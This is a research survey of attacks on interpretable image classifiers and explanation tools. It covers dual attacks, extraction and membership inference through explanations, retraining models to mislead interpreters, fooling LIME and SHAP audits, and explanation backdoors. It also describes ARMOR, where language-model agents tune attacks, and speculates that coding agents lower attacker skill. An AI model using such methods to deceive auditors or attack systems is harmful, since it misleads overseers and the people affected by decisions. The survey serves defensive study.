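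The journal version also compares QuScore with an older method, the Hybrid Attack, which also starts from surrogate-made pictures but does not take the interpreter into account. On ImageNet, with ResNet-50 as QuScore's surrogate, the Hybrid Attack had similar success rates but needed 370 to 890 queries on average, and its maps overlapped poorly with the originals. The poor overlap may not be due to leaving out the interpreter, because the Hybrid Attack's pictures also had an average noise rate of 0.64, against 0.20 for QuScore, and that much noise could disturb a map by itself. A better control would be QuScore with the map term removed from the surrogate stage and everything else unchanged.

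The attack's most obvious weakness is that the classifier tends to have low confidence in the wrong labels. The search stops at the first wrong label, when the picture has only just crossed the border between two classes. Confidence was above 0.60 for every original photograph in the test but averaged 0.55 or less for the altered ones. An operator who accepted only labels with a confidence above 0.60 would have kept every original in this test and rejected many of the altered photographs. Abdukhamidov and colleagues suggest making the search aim for a confident wrong answer, which would presumably take more queries.

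### Attacking with labels alone

A service can return only a label, without probabilities. *Towards Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* (Zhan, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) describes the first attack on interpretable systems for this setting, called DBAA. It is designed to make the classifier output a wrong class chosen by the attacker, a harder goal than QuScore's, while keeping the interpreter's map close to the original. The paper reports high success rates and high IoU scores for every combination of classifier and interpreter tested.

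Attackers who can see only the target's labels commonly start with a picture that already has the label they want. To get the dog photograph labelled "goldfish", they take a picture that the target labels "goldfish" and move it in small steps towards the dog photograph, keeping only the steps after which the label is still "goldfish". The picture ends up looking like the dog while staying just on the goldfish side of the border. This tends to take many queries, because the attacker learns from each one only which side of the border the picture is on.

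A label carries no information about the explanation, so an attacker who wants to control the map needs either maps returned by the service or a surrogate interpreter, such as the one QuScore uses.

Withholding probabilities wouldn't stop QuScore completely, because only its genetic search needs them. The first five queries just check whether a prepared picture gets a wrong label. Judging by the median, an attacker who stopped after those five would still succeed in about half of all attempts. Withholding probabilities would therefore mainly protect the pictures for which the surrogate alone doesn't produce a successful attack.

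### Building a copy of the target first

An attacker can also train the surrogate on the target's own outputs, so that it imitates that particular model. *Single-Class Target-Specific Attack against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2023) does this with an attack called SingleADV, which also has a different goal from the others. It computes one pattern of changes for a whole class. Adding this pattern to any photograph of a dog should change the label to "goose" but leave the map on the dog. Photographs of tractors or wolves should keep their labels when the same pattern is added.

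To compute the pattern, the attack repeatedly draws a batch of photographs, half of them dogs and half from other classes. The loss for the dogs falls as the classifier gets closer to predicting "goose" and as the maps get closer to their originals. The loss for the other half aims to keep results for the remaining classes unchanged. The attack balances the two halves so that neither dominates, averages their gradients and updates the pattern, keeping it within a fixed limit per colour value. The attacker can then add the finished pattern to any picture in a single step, without queries.

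Finding one pattern that works on every dog photograph is harder than finding a separate change for each, and the success rates are lower. With full access to the classifier and interpreter, SingleADV succeeded on 74% of photographs on average, ranging from 60% to 87% across classifiers, interpreters and pairs of classes. The mean IoU stayed above 0.6 for CAM and gradient saliency but was much lower for MASK. The pattern also changed the label of about 33% of photographs from other classes, compared with 41.5% for an earlier attack of this type. Abdukhamidov and colleagues call this a limited impact. If the pattern reached every input, for example through a tampered camera, about a third of unrelated pictures would be misclassified and somebody would probably notice. An attacker who adds it only to chosen dog photographs avoids this problem.

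For the black-box test, Abdukhamidov and colleagues chose Bei Ke, a scene-identification app from Google Play. They used two program-analysis tools to learn how the app calls its neural network, then called the network directly. They had it label ImageNet's training photographs, 1,300 per class, which would come to about 1.3 million labels for all 1,000 classes. They trained two student networks, VGG-11 and VGG-16, on those labels and computed the pattern on the students.

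The pattern fooled the students in over 60% and over 70% of cases, but the app in only about 30% and 50%. The test used 30 photographs, so the 95% confidence intervals for the app run from roughly 14% to 46% and from 32% to 68%. Even the lower rate shows that the attack can work on a deployed model, but 30 photographs are too few to establish how often it would work or which student is the better copy.

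The app gives no explanations, so it was not an interpretable system, and the test measured only ordinary misclassification. To test explanations as well, Abdukhamidov and colleagues ran a controlled version with ResNet-50 as the target and VGG-16 as the student. About 60% of attacks succeeded, with an IoU above 0.6 on the target's maps. They infer that the app's maps would look similarly normal if it had any. This is a guess, since nobody has seen maps from the app's model, and the attack had already worked less well on that model than on ResNet-50.

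Attacking a network on one's own phone is much easier than attacking a remote service, because nobody counts the queries and the altered picture reaches the network without passing through a camera. The attacker may even be able to extract the network from the app and use a white-box attack.

The most worrying black-box result is the attack by Abdukhamidov and colleagues, in the journal paper on AdvEdge, on a classifier that sorts MRI brain scans into four categories. They trained the target on one public collection and the surrogate, which had a different architecture, on another. They prepared altered scans on the surrogate and added a genetic algorithm to improve transfer. The target misclassified 90% of 200 altered scans, with an IoU of 0.86 between the maps before and after the attack.

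Unlike in QuScore's tests, the surrogate and target here were trained on different collections, which makes the result more realistic. The attacker still has to find scans much like the target's training data. Abdukhamidov and colleagues call this reasonable, because an attacker needs to know what kind of input the system takes anyway. However, public collections of medical images often share scans, and the paper doesn't check whether these two overlap. It also doesn't report how many queries the genetic algorithm used, so the 90% can't be compared with a pure transfer rate. The IoU may also make the attack look better than it is, as with the skin lesions in 2018, because the brain sits in about the same place in many scans.

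### Disturbing only the explanation

An attack that changes only the explanation has a simpler task, since the predicted class must stay the same. The attack in *eXIAA* (2025) uses pixels from another image and needs no gradients or search.

Suppose the target labels a photograph "dog" and "cat" is the runner-up. The attacker goes through a stock of cat pictures, finds the one that the target most confidently labels "cat", and obtains its attribution map. The map shows which pixels make that picture look like a cat to the target. The attacker selects the top share $k$ of them and blends them faintly into the dog photograph at the same positions:

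$$\hat x[i] = (1-\alpha)\,x[i] + \alpha\,\bar x[i]$$

Here $x$ is the dog photograph, $\bar x$ is the cat picture and $\alpha$ is the strength of the blend. With $\alpha = 0.09$, a colour value can change by at most 23 of the 255 brightness steps, and by less where the pictures are similar.

The tests used two classifiers, ResNet-18 and the vision transformer ViT-B16, and three interpreters. The table gives results for one interpreter, DeepLIFT SHAP, which compares a picture with a set of reference pictures and divides the difference in output among the pixels. The change in the explanation is the sum of the absolute changes divided by the total of the original map, so 100% means the changes add up to as much as the original map. Each cell gives the result for the attack first and for random noise second, with $\alpha = 0.09$.

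| Share of pixels injected | ResNet-18 | ViT-B16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23% / 27% | 61% / 31% |
| 5% | 48% / 50% | 109% / 59% |
| 20% | 78% / 69% | 149% / 86% |

Against the transformer, the attack changes the map about twice as much as noise does. Against ResNet-18 with this interpreter, noise changes the map slightly more when the attacker injects few pixels, which is also when people are least likely to notice the attack. The attack also alters the picture more than noise does, as measured by structural similarity, so part of its advantage may come from the larger disturbance. Comparing the two at equal visibility would test this.

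The classifier's confidence in the original class changed by about 5 percentage points on average in the 20% row. That average doesn't show how often the predicted class stayed the same, as an explanation-only attack requires. The attacker also can't choose which area the new map highlights, so they can't use the attack to direct a doctor's attention to a particular spot.

The attack takes a single step, but it also needs one query per candidate to find the cat picture that the target classifies most confidently. The target has to return explanations as well as probabilities, including for the attacker's own cat pictures. The experiments in *eXIAA* therefore apply to services that show their explanation maps to users, and a service that keeps its maps for internal reviewers would block this version. QuScore needs no explanations from the target.

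### What the attacks take for granted

In the tests of dual attacks with full results, the attacker always used the same interpreter as the target system. When QuScore prepared its images with CAM on the surrogate, the evaluation used CAM on the target, and likewise for gradient saliency. An outsider who never sees a map cannot know which interpreter a company's reviewers use, so black-box success rates for a wrong guess would be more informative than more rates for a right one. Given how poorly maps transferred between interpreters in 2018, many attacks prepared with the wrong interpreter might still fool the classifier but produce an odd map.

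The attacks also seem to assume ready access to training data. This is reasonable for everyday objects such as dogs, because public photographs of them are plentiful. It is a stronger assumption for a factory's defect detector or a bank's document scanner, because nobody outside the organisation has comparable pictures. An attacker would have to collect labels from the target, as SingleADV does, and would still need suitable pictures to submit.

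The query counts seem modest compared with the limits that the attacks allow. A few hundred queries probably wouldn't stand out on a busy photo service, but they might on a hospital system that handles dozens of scans a day, particularly if they were all variations on one scan, as they are in genetic search. SingleADV instead uses a very large number of unrelated pictures long before the attack and none during it.

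All of these attacks also assume that the altered values reach the classifier intact. An image uploaded to a web service may arrive almost intact, although compression and resizing can undo small changes. In its own tests, QuScore still caused misclassification in 81% to 100% of ImageNet cases despite simple input-cleaning steps. For brain scans, the attacker would have to change the file between the scanner and the classifier, which takes a dishonest insider or a break-in to the hospital's network. Someone with that much access could perhaps swap the scan or edit the report instead. The attack's advantage is that the altered scan still looks right to a radiologist.

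One research group, led by Abdukhamidov and Abuhmed, produced QuScore, SingleADV and the brain-scan result. It has published its code, so replication should be fairly easy. DBAA is the only black-box dual attack here from another group.

### Whether AI agents reduce the skill required

Attackers need skill as well as access. To prepare these pictures, they have to choose a surrogate, set the weight of each loss term, and recognise when a search has stalled. In 2026, language models can do much of this kind of work, so attackers may need less skill than before, even where they still need the same access.

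*ARMOR* (Lee, Korgialas and colleagues, 2026) tests the idea on detectors that label pictures as real or fake. A model that can read images first describes the picture and points out regions such as faces or hair. A language model then sets the perturbation budget and the required similarity to the original. Three established attacks run in parallel on two surrogate detectors, and other language-model agents adjust each attack's settings after every round. Another component blends the three results. If progress stalls, a "strategist" raises the budget and relaxes the similarity requirement.

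On 710 fake pictures, the system fooled both surrogates every time and an unseen ViT-B/16 detector 39.6% of the time. The best rival method reached 19.6%, a gap far too large to be chance with this many pictures. The blending step scores its candidates partly by the unseen detector's confidence, with up to 10,000 queries per picture, so the attack needs the same kind of access as QuScore, although Lee and colleagues describe the attacker as having no access to that detector.

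It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the agents. Without the model that describes the picture, success fell to 0.6%, and simply averaging the three attacks gave 1.0%. But TI-FGSM, an ordinary transfer attack with no agents, scored 15.1%, so removing agents can't be the only reason the reduced versions did so badly. Those versions also altered the pictures less. Structural similarity was 0.70 for the full system, 0.81 without the describing model and 0.96 for plain averaging. The full system may owe part of its success to making more visible changes.

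The experiment contains no interpreter and no human attackers, so it can't show whether a novice could carry out a dual attack. A direct test would give people without training in machine learning the same target, give only some of them an agent, and compare the two groups' joint success rates. I would expect the agent to help, less because of ARMOR than because the code for AdvEdge, QuScore and SingleADV is public and current coding agents can readily install and adapt it. ARMOR's language models, at 32 billion parameters each, are also much weaker than the strongest available at the end of 2026. But an agent can't supply access, so help with the settings is of little use to someone who lacks similar training data or can't get an altered file to the classifier.

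### Requirements and results side by side

The percentages below are misclassification rates except in the row for eXIAA. A dash marks an unspecified quantity.

| Attack | Access to the target | Data or models the attacker holds | Queries | Condition for success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV2 | classifier and interpreter in full | the picture | none | one chosen wrong class | 96–100% |
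| QuScore | class probabilities | surrogate trained on the same collection | mean 158–480, median 5, limit 50,000 | any wrong class | 95–100% on ImageNet; median IoU above 0.8 |
| DBAA | label only | – | – | one chosen wrong class | high success and IoU |
| SingleADV, app | labels from the app's network | ImageNet photographs to train a student | 1,300 per class, before the attack | one chosen wrong class for a whole class of objects | about 30% and 50%; no interpreter |
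| SingleADV, controlled test | labels from ResNet-50 | ImageNet photographs to train a student | – | as above | about 60%; IoU above 0.6 |
| AdvEdge, brain scans | model output | similar public scans | – | misclassification | 90%; IoU 0.86 |
| eXIAA | probabilities and explanations | pictures of the runner-up class | one per candidate picture | changed explanation, same class | map changes by 23–149% in the settings shown above |
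| ARMOR | detector's confidence | two surrogate detectors | up to 10,000 per picture | "real" instead of "fake" | 39.6%; no interpreter |

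## What published explanations reveal to an attacker

A company that keeps its classifier's parameters secret can still reveal them through its explanations. The simplest case is a linear model, $f(x) = w\cdot x$, whose gradient is $w$ for every input. If a service returned the gradient as an explanation, a single query would reveal the whole model.

*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) proved a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, provided the units' input weights are linearly independent. The gradient of such a network jumps at each fold, and the jump identifies the hidden unit responsible. In the two-input example from earlier, $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, the gradient jumps from $(0,1)$ to $(1,0)$, and the difference, $(1,-1)$, gives the hidden unit's input weights. The algorithm finds the folds by binary search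 along a random line and works out the signs afterwards. With $h$ hidden units, it needs on the order of $h\log h$ queries, regardless of the number of input values, $d$. An attacker who sees only the outputs needs at least on the order of $dh$ queries.

For deeper networks, Milli and colleagues trained a copy to match the target's gradients as well as its outputs. Their copy of a small convolutional network for handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries with gradients, compared with 1,000 without them. For the larger networks VGG-11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the picture, a common way to make maps more readable, made almost no difference to the attack.

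For the digits, the attacker didn't need suitable pictures. With random noise as input, the copy reached 84% after 10 gradient queries, compared with 71% after 10,000 ordinary queries. This makes the attacker's lack of data like the target's, discussed in the last section, less of an obstacle, though the same method got the copy to only 50% on the CIFAR-10 photographs.

An attacker who isn't given the gradient can still estimate it by changing one input value at a time and recording how the output changes. For a 224-by-224 colour photograph, this takes 150,529 queries and requires precise outputs, so a service that returns the gradient reduces about 150,000 queries to one. A heatmap on a web page is less useful to an attacker than a raw gradient because it usually drops the signs and rescales the values.

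### Five ways to get an explanation

The 2026 *SoK* (systematisation of knowledge) on explanation-assisted attacks objects to the term "black-box" because papers use it both for services that return a single label and for those that return full gradients. It also lists five ways an attacker can obtain explanations, and treats these separately from what the attacker knows about the model.

| Route | Example | Would ending public explanations close it? |
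|---|---|---|
| Released by the target | the service returns a map with each answer | yes |
| Derived by the attacker | the attacker computes a map on a surrogate, or from the target's outputs | no |
| Secondary disclosure | someone shares or steals another person's report | not for reports that already exist |
| Privileged access | an insider uses quantities from training or debugging | no |
| Released global artifact | the company publishes a simple model that approximates the real one | not once it is public |

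The second route matters most for evasion. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, 2025) attacks a remote classifier that returns no explanations. The attack computes GradCAM maps on a local surrogate trained for the same task and uses them to confine its changes to the relevant parts of the image. Restricting what the remote service publishes would not prevent this.

Secondary disclosure threatens the person in the picture rather than the model. An attribution map preserves some of the picture's layout, and the *SoK* describes attacks that reconstruct private images from leaked maps.

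### Copying the model and identifying its training data

Model extraction, the theft of a model by querying it, is a security problem as well as a commercial one, because an attacker can prepare dual attacks on the copy, as SingleADV does. If the copy also reproduces the target's maps, the intended map may transfer better to the target. Yan and colleagues, whose work the *SoK* covers, trained copies on both predictions and maps, which raised accuracy by about 1 to 9 percentage points depending on the image collection. The *SoK* excludes ordinary evasion attacks, so it does not show how much such copies would help a dual attack.

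Explanations can greatly reduce the number of queries an attacker needs to copy a model, but the attack can still take millions. Miura and colleagues copied a CIFAR-10 classifier without any of its data. With gradient explanations, they reached 81% accuracy after 2.5 million queries, compared with 20 million for their rerun of an attack without explanations.

In membership inference, an attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. That fact alone can be private, for instance when the data came from a cancer clinic. Explanations help the attacker because models tend to be more confident about pictures they were trained on. Small changes to such a picture barely move the output, so its attribution scores tend to be small and vary little. In tests by Liu and colleagues, also in the *SoK*, attacks guided by explanations identified 2.2% to 3.7% of training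 pictures while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others. For 10,000 pictures of each kind, that is 220 to 370 correct identifications and about 10 false ones.

How much of this is due to the explanations is another matter. The *SoK* defines the contribution of an explanation $e$ as

$$\Delta = M(A \mid o, e, K, Q) - M(A \mid o, K, Q)$$

where $M$ is the success of attack $A$, $o$ the model's ordinary output, $K$ the attacker's other knowledge and $Q$ the number of queries. Everything except $e$ has to stay the same. Liu and colleagues also ran a version without explanations, and it too clearly beat older attacks, so part of their success came from the new querying method.

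*DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) introduced a stronger attack that uses only the explanations and tested it on 15 explanation methods with three collections of small images. The attack detected up to 74.9% more leakage than the earlier attack. Measured leakage is therefore a lower bound, and an explanation method that looks safe may only have been tested against weak attacks.

### Using explanations to evade a classifier

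The pixels that an attribution map highlights are natural places to attack. Vu, Lai and Nguyen (2024) test this in *XSub*, using maps that the target returns. Their attack replaces the most important pixel of the dog photograph with the most important pixel of a picture from another class, using factors that amplify the change. On CIFAR-10, success with one pixel rose from 10.30% without amplification to 79.62% with the strongest setting. That setting subtracts 100 times the pixel's normalised value, which usually gives a number that an image file can't store, so the higher rate may not carry over to uploaded pictures. The paper doesn't compare the attack with an equally large change to a random pixel, which would isolate $\Delta$.

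**Malware.** *Explainability-Guided Adversarial Attacks on Transformer-Based Malware Detectors using Control Flow Graphs* (Wheeler, Aryal and Gupta, 2026) attacks a detector that reads a Windows program as a sequence of 16 function names. The attacker has white-box access, computes integrated gradients for each piece of a name, and adds them up to score the whole function. The attacker then replaces every function that has a positive score for "malicious" with an invented import, such as a random ten-character name ending in ".dll", and queries the detector again. This repeats for up to five rounds.

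The figures below are averages over three trials of 2,500 malware samples each. Some samples contained no function with a positive score, so the attack had nothing to replace. Wheeler and colleagues call these samples "unimprovable" and give success rates with and without them.

| Training collection | Rounds allowed | Success, all samples | Success, unimprovable samples excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
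| about 9,600 programs | 1 | 87.72% | 97.24% |
| about 9,600 programs | 5 | 90.81% | 99.65% |
| about 148,000 programs | 1 | 61.51% | 85.40% |
| about 148,000 programs | 3 | 69.88% | 96.95% |
| about 148,000 programs | 5 | 67.36% | 88.21% |

With the larger collection and one round, about 1,800 of the 2,500 samples were improvable. Excluding the other 28% raises the success rate by 24 points, although the number of evasions stays the same. The lower rate is the relevant one for a defender, because an attacker whose program can't be improved has still failed. The paper's conclusion reports "close to 100%" and 94% for the two collections, figures that are consistent only with the rates that exclude unimprovable samples.

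Wheeler and colleagues suggest that in unimprovable samples, positive and negative scores within a name cancel out. If no function has a positive score, the total can't be positive. The completeness property of integrated gradients then implies that the detector must also rate the baseline input at least as malicious as the program itself (approximation errors and special tokens aside). A different baseline might make some of these samples improvable.

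The attack changed the list of function names but never produced a working program. To produce one, the malware's author would have to move code into separate library files, which Wheeler and colleagues consider fairly simple with the source code but harder when many functions must move. They also didn't try replacing the same number of functions at random, which might do quite well with only 16 names in the input.

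**Object detectors.** An object detector draws a box around each object in a picture and labels it. Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Out-of-the-box*, attack such systems without access to their internals or to any explanations. Their tool, BlackCAtt, hides parts of the picture and checks the detector's output to find a small set of pixels that produces the same detection by itself. It then changes only pixels in that set. For the detector YOLO, about 62% of these sets extended beyond the box, so an attacker can sometimes make a cat's box disappear by altering only the background.

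Navaratnarajah and colleagues also added this guidance to existing attacks, which allows a fairly direct comparison of each attack with and without it. The table shows results for Sparse-RS, an attack that changes at most 0.5% of the picture's values, when used on YOLO. Visible difference is a score from a neural network trained to compare pictures, where 0 means identical.

| Goal | Success, without / with guidance | Mean queries | Visible difference |
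|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the detection | 76.9% / 64.1% | 432 / 268 | 0.241 / 0.065 |
| Change its label | 5.6% / 3.2% | 930 / 641 | 0.218 / 0.066 |
| Add a false detection | 88.2% / 73.7% | 104 / 173 | 0.223 / 0.059 |

Guidance made the changes much less visible but lowered the success rate for every goal. The query figures also leave out the search for the pixels, which takes about 2,125 model calls per picture. Even if the attacker reuses one search for all three goals on a picture, the guided attack takes about 3,210 queries in total, compared with about 1,470 without guidance. If the service published the important pixels itself, the attacker could skip the search, and the guided total would fall by two thirds, to about 1,080.

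Neither experiment is a dual attack, because the attackers don't try to keep the explanation normal. They also compute the explanations themselves, so the results measure how much an explanation helps an attacker who has one.

### What a service can hold back, and who pays for it

**Coarser maps.** A class activation map comes from only 49 numbers, far fewer than a raw gradient contains. This should make the map less useful for copying the model, but similarly coarse GradCAM maps helped in some of the extraction and membership attacks that the *SoK* reviews. Coarse maps also give honest users less detail. A blob over the dog is enough to check "dog" against "goldfish" but not one breed against another, and people in the user study described earlier already accepted too many wrong breed labels.

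**Added noise.** Ben Hmida and colleagues combined noise, clipping of extreme scores and masking. These measures cut membership leakage by 46.5% to 95%, with an average loss of explanation utility of at most 3.3%. But a defence against one attack may do little against another. In an extraction attack covered by the *SoK*, perturbing the explanations changed the copied model's accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points. If the service draws new noise for each answer, attackers can also request the same map repeatedly and average the results. Averaging 100 answers reduces the noise to a tenth, while honest users who ask once still get the full noise. Returning the same answer for the same picture prevents this, but attackers can get around it by submitting slightly different pictures.

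**Private explanations.** Differential privacy adds calibrated randomness so that results are almost equally likely with or without any one protected item. When it covers a classifier's training, explanations computed only from that classifier carry the same guarantee for the training records. This doesn't protect a user's own picture or stop anyone from copying the model. Liu and colleagues also found that practical settings could substantially damage both accuracy and explanations. *XRand* (2022) applies a local form of differential privacy to the explanation itself by shuffling some of the most important features. More shuffling makes the published ranking match the model's real one less closely.

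*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) presents a method that avoids false explanations altogether, though only for models made of if-then rules. Suppose a bank's rule rejects everyone with an income below $5,000. The bank tells a rejected 20-year-old that it rejects applicants with an income below $5,000 who are 20 or younger. This is true, but it tells a competitor less about the rule. The method picks the extra conditions so that the statement covers as few people in the bank's data as possible. Zhong and colleagues call such explanations "completely faithful", but they can mislead an applicant who wants to know what to change. The 20-year-old may conclude that age was part of the reason, wait a year and be rejected again.

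A service can restrict access to its explanations by limiting queries or showing maps only to trusted staff. But users and adversaries interact with explanations in similar ways, according to an earlier *SoK* on explainability in computer security by Nadeem, Vos and colleagues. A strict limit therefore hinders an auditor who needs thousands of maps, while an attacker can spread requests over many accounts. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) adds that monitoring only slows an attacker who probes the model, and that an attacker can instead train a proxy on harmless-looking queries. It also points out that many systems, such as hospital software that looks for unusual access to patient records, have no public query interface.

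Withholding maps completely has more serious drawbacks, because people lose a way to contest decisions about them, and in areas such as lending the law may require an explanation. It does make dual attacks harder, though. An attacker who receives maps can work out which interpreter produces them and check the map of each altered picture before using it. Without maps, the attacker has to guess the interpreter.

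## Attackers who can alter the model or its training data

Apart from the experiments on prototype networks, the attacks described so far change only the input image. A model's supplier, its owner or a company that trains it for someone else can change the model instead. ADV2 needs hundreds of optimisation steps for every image, whereas an attacker who controls training optimises once, and the resulting model then produces misleading maps for every image, or for every image that carries a trigger. Adding the trigger takes almost no computation.

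These attackers have no perturbation budget, but the altered model has to pass the buyer's tests. Noppel and Wressnegger's *SoK* distinguishes two versions of this constraint. The model must either be about as accurate as an untampered one or give nearly the same answers, including the same mistakes. The second is stricter, since two models that are each 90% accurate can disagree on up to 20% of inputs.

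The attacker may also be the party under audit, such as the model's developer, who already has all the access the attack needs. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, imagine a developer whose income-prediction model turns out to rely on race. Regulators will check the model's accuracy and fairness, and the developer finds it easier to change the explanation than to fix the model.

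The attack is easier still if the owner also supplies the explanations. Baniecki and Biecek describe a provider that decides with a biased model and returns the explanations of a fair-looking surrogate. The decisions don't change, so accuracy doesn't drop. The attacks below apply when somebody else runs the interpreter.

### Retraining a model to mislead its interpreter

Heo and colleagues start with a trained ImageNet classifier and train it further on a combined loss:

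$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_C + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_F$$

$\mathcal{L}_C$ is the ordinary classification loss, and $\mathcal{L}_F$ measures how far the maps are from what the attacker wants. The attacker needs the model's parameters and suitable training pictures, but not the pictures that users will later submit.

One version makes the map highlight the frame of every picture, wherever the object is. Another lowers the scores of the pixels that originally scored highest, and a third moves the map's centre of mass. The attack succeeds on a picture if the resulting map meets a threshold. For the frame version, the map's mean squared difference from the target must be at most 0.2. Heo and colleagues set these thresholds empirically, so the success rates depend partly on their judgement. The table gives results for GradCAM on 10,000 validation pictures.

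| | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame highlighted | 89.2% | 97.3% | 81.8% |
| Top pixels drained | 96.0% | 99.9% | 98.3% |
| Centre moved | 81.0% | 67.3% | 72.7% |
| Accuracy before | 72.4% | 76.1% | 74.4% |
| Accuracy after | 70.6–72.1% | 74.2–74.7% | 72.4–73.7% |

Accuracy falls by at most 2 percentage points, which a buyer without the original model would have no reason to notice. Success rates varied more, from 26.6% to 99.9%, for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an interpreter that passes the class score back through the network layer by layer.

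A fourth version swaps the explanations of two classes, so that the map for "African elephant" highlights a fire engine in the same picture. With LRP, this worked on about 95% of test pictures for VGG19 but on none for DenseNet121.

Heo and colleagues tested whether a retrained DenseNet121 with drained maps had really started to use the frame, which would make its new map correct. They disturbed pixels in order of importance and measured the class score. Following the original map's order lowered the score almost equally for the original and retrained models. Following the new map's order lowered it less than a random order did for both models. The retrained model therefore still relied on much the same pixels as before, and its new map was wrong. This is more direct evidence for the prediction-interpretation gap than ADV2 provides, because it checks what the model uses.

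Adding small random noise to the parameters did not expose or undo the manipulation, and a model trained to resist adversarial inputs was also vulnerable. SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the picture, was harder to mislead. Misleading it convincingly lowered top-5 accuracy (the share of pictures whose true class is among the model's five best guesses) by around 10%, which a buyer would probably notice.

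### Hiding a biased model from LIME and SHAP

An outside auditor often can't see a model's parameters. LIME and SHAP need only its outputs, so they are popular for auditing decisions about people, such as loans or bail.

To explain a decision about one applicant, LIME makes many altered copies of the applicant's record, asks the model about each, and fits a simple linear model $g$ to the answers. It chooses $g$ to minimise

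$$\sum_{x'} \pi_x(x')\,\big[f(x') - g(x')\big]^2 + \Omega(g)$$

where $x'$ is an altered copy, $\pi_x(x')$ gives more weight to copies close to the real record, and $\Omega(g)$ penalises explanations that use many features. The coefficients of $g$ are the explanation. SHAP works similarly, but it makes its copies by replacing some of the applicant's values with typical values from a background set. Its weights come from game theory and ensure that the scores add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one.

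Both methods query the model about people who don't exist. Random noise can turn two previous convictions into 1.3, and SHAP can give a 19-year-old the criminal record of a much older person. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploit this with a model made of three parts:

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real record}\\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

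Here $f$ is the biased model and $\psi$ is a harmless one. The third part is a detector, an ordinary random forest trained to tell real records from altered copies. Real applicants get the biased decision, while most of the auditor's artificial queries go to the harmless model. The owner needs control of the deployed system, a sample of real data and a good idea of which method the auditor will use, because detectors built for LIME did not work against SHAP.

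In the tests, $f$ used only race or gender, and $\psi$ used one irrelevant feature. The attack succeeded on a record if the irrelevant feature replaced the sensitive one at the top of the explanation. "Agreement" is the share of real records on which the combined model gave the same answer as $f$.

| Collection | Records | Success, LIME | Success, SHAP | Agreement, LIME | Agreement, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
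| COMPAS (reoffending risk) | 6,172 | 100% | 84% | 100% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 1,000 | 91% | 85% | 100% | 80% |

Agreement serves the same purpose as accuracy here, since the attacker wants the biased decisions to survive. The attack on LIME does not reduce agreement, but the attack on SHAP does, and it removes more of the bias than the drop in agreement suggests. If the harmless model $\psi$ matches the biased model $f$ on half of all records by chance, 75% agreement means that the detector sent about half of the real records to $\psi$. The model with the perfect score against SHAP on Communities and Crime had therefore lost much of the bias it was hiding.

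Changing the methods' settings didn't help the auditor much. The attack on LIME worked equally well across a wide range of neighbourhood sizes, and the attack on SHAP still worked when the number of background records changed. Using two irrelevant features in $\psi$ instead of one lowered the SHAP attack's success rate to 67% on COMPAS and 71% on Communities and Crime, because SHAP spreads the scores over several features.

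A simpler test would expose models as crude as these. If a model decides by race alone, an auditor can detect this by comparing real outcomes by race, without needing an explanation of the model. This requires records of real decisions that include race, which an auditor may not have. Subtler biases would also be harder to find this way, but Slack and colleagues did not test whether the attack hides them equally well.

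The direct countermeasure is to make the artificial records more realistic. *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* (Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag, 2024) credits Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja with such a proposal. Slack and colleagues varied the detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect detector. LIME became very vulnerable only above about 0.8, whereas SHAP started to become vulnerable at about 0.45. More realistic samples should therefore protect LIME sooner than SHAP.

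Another countermeasure, Carmichael and Scheirer's CAD-Detect (2023), looks for the switch between the two models. It compares the model's answer for each record with its answers for similar records, and reports an attack if the answers fit much worse on artificial records than on real ones. A companion method discards the artificial records that fit badly before computing the explanation. Kumar and Kasyap's *Crushing the Evidence* (2026) tested CAD-Detect against a stand-in for the Slack attack on four datasets. The stand-in scored between 0.19 and 0.22, above the alarm threshold of about 0.11, so CAD-Detect caught it on all four. A newer attack that the paper describes escaped detection on all four.

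*SHLIME* (2025) repeats the COMPAS experiment with combinations of LIME and SHAP, some of which were better at revealing the hidden bias. But according to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a 2020 result shows that for any explanation method meeting certain natural conditions, someone can construct data and models for which the method can't distinguish a fair model from an unfair one. Explanations can still be useful in an audit, but an explanation that shows no bias doesn't prove that the model is fair.

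### Triggers that change the explanation

The models that Heo and colleagues retrained produce misleading maps for every picture, so anyone who looks at a few maps may become suspicious. A model with a backdoor produces normal maps unless the picture contains a trigger.

In *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System*, Fang and Choromanska (2020) built a backdoor that changes the explanation and is meant to leave the classification alone. The attacker trains a model to keep the original explanation maps for ordinary pictures, but to produce maps that highlight the frame or avoid the object when a picture contains the trigger. The attacker then publishes the model for others to download.

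The triggers look harmless. For photographs of birds, the trigger was "Nashville", a popular photo filter. For chest X-rays, it was a moiré pattern, the faint lines that appear when somebody photographs a screen. A doctor who photographs an X-ray on a monitor could therefore set off the backdoor by accident.

A single backdoor also misled three interpreters at once: GradCAM, SimpleGrad (another name for gradient saliency) and VisualBackProp, which uses no gradients. Fang and Choromanska added the three map losses together in training. Success again means passing a threshold that they chose by eye for each network and interpreter. They report a success rate for each interpreter, but not the share of pictures on which the attack misled all three. That share can't exceed the lowest of the three rates, and it is smallest when the attack's failures against each interpreter fall on different pictures.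 The last column gives these upper and lower limits.

| Network and data | Intended map | GradCAM | SimpleGrad | VisualBackProp | All three misled |
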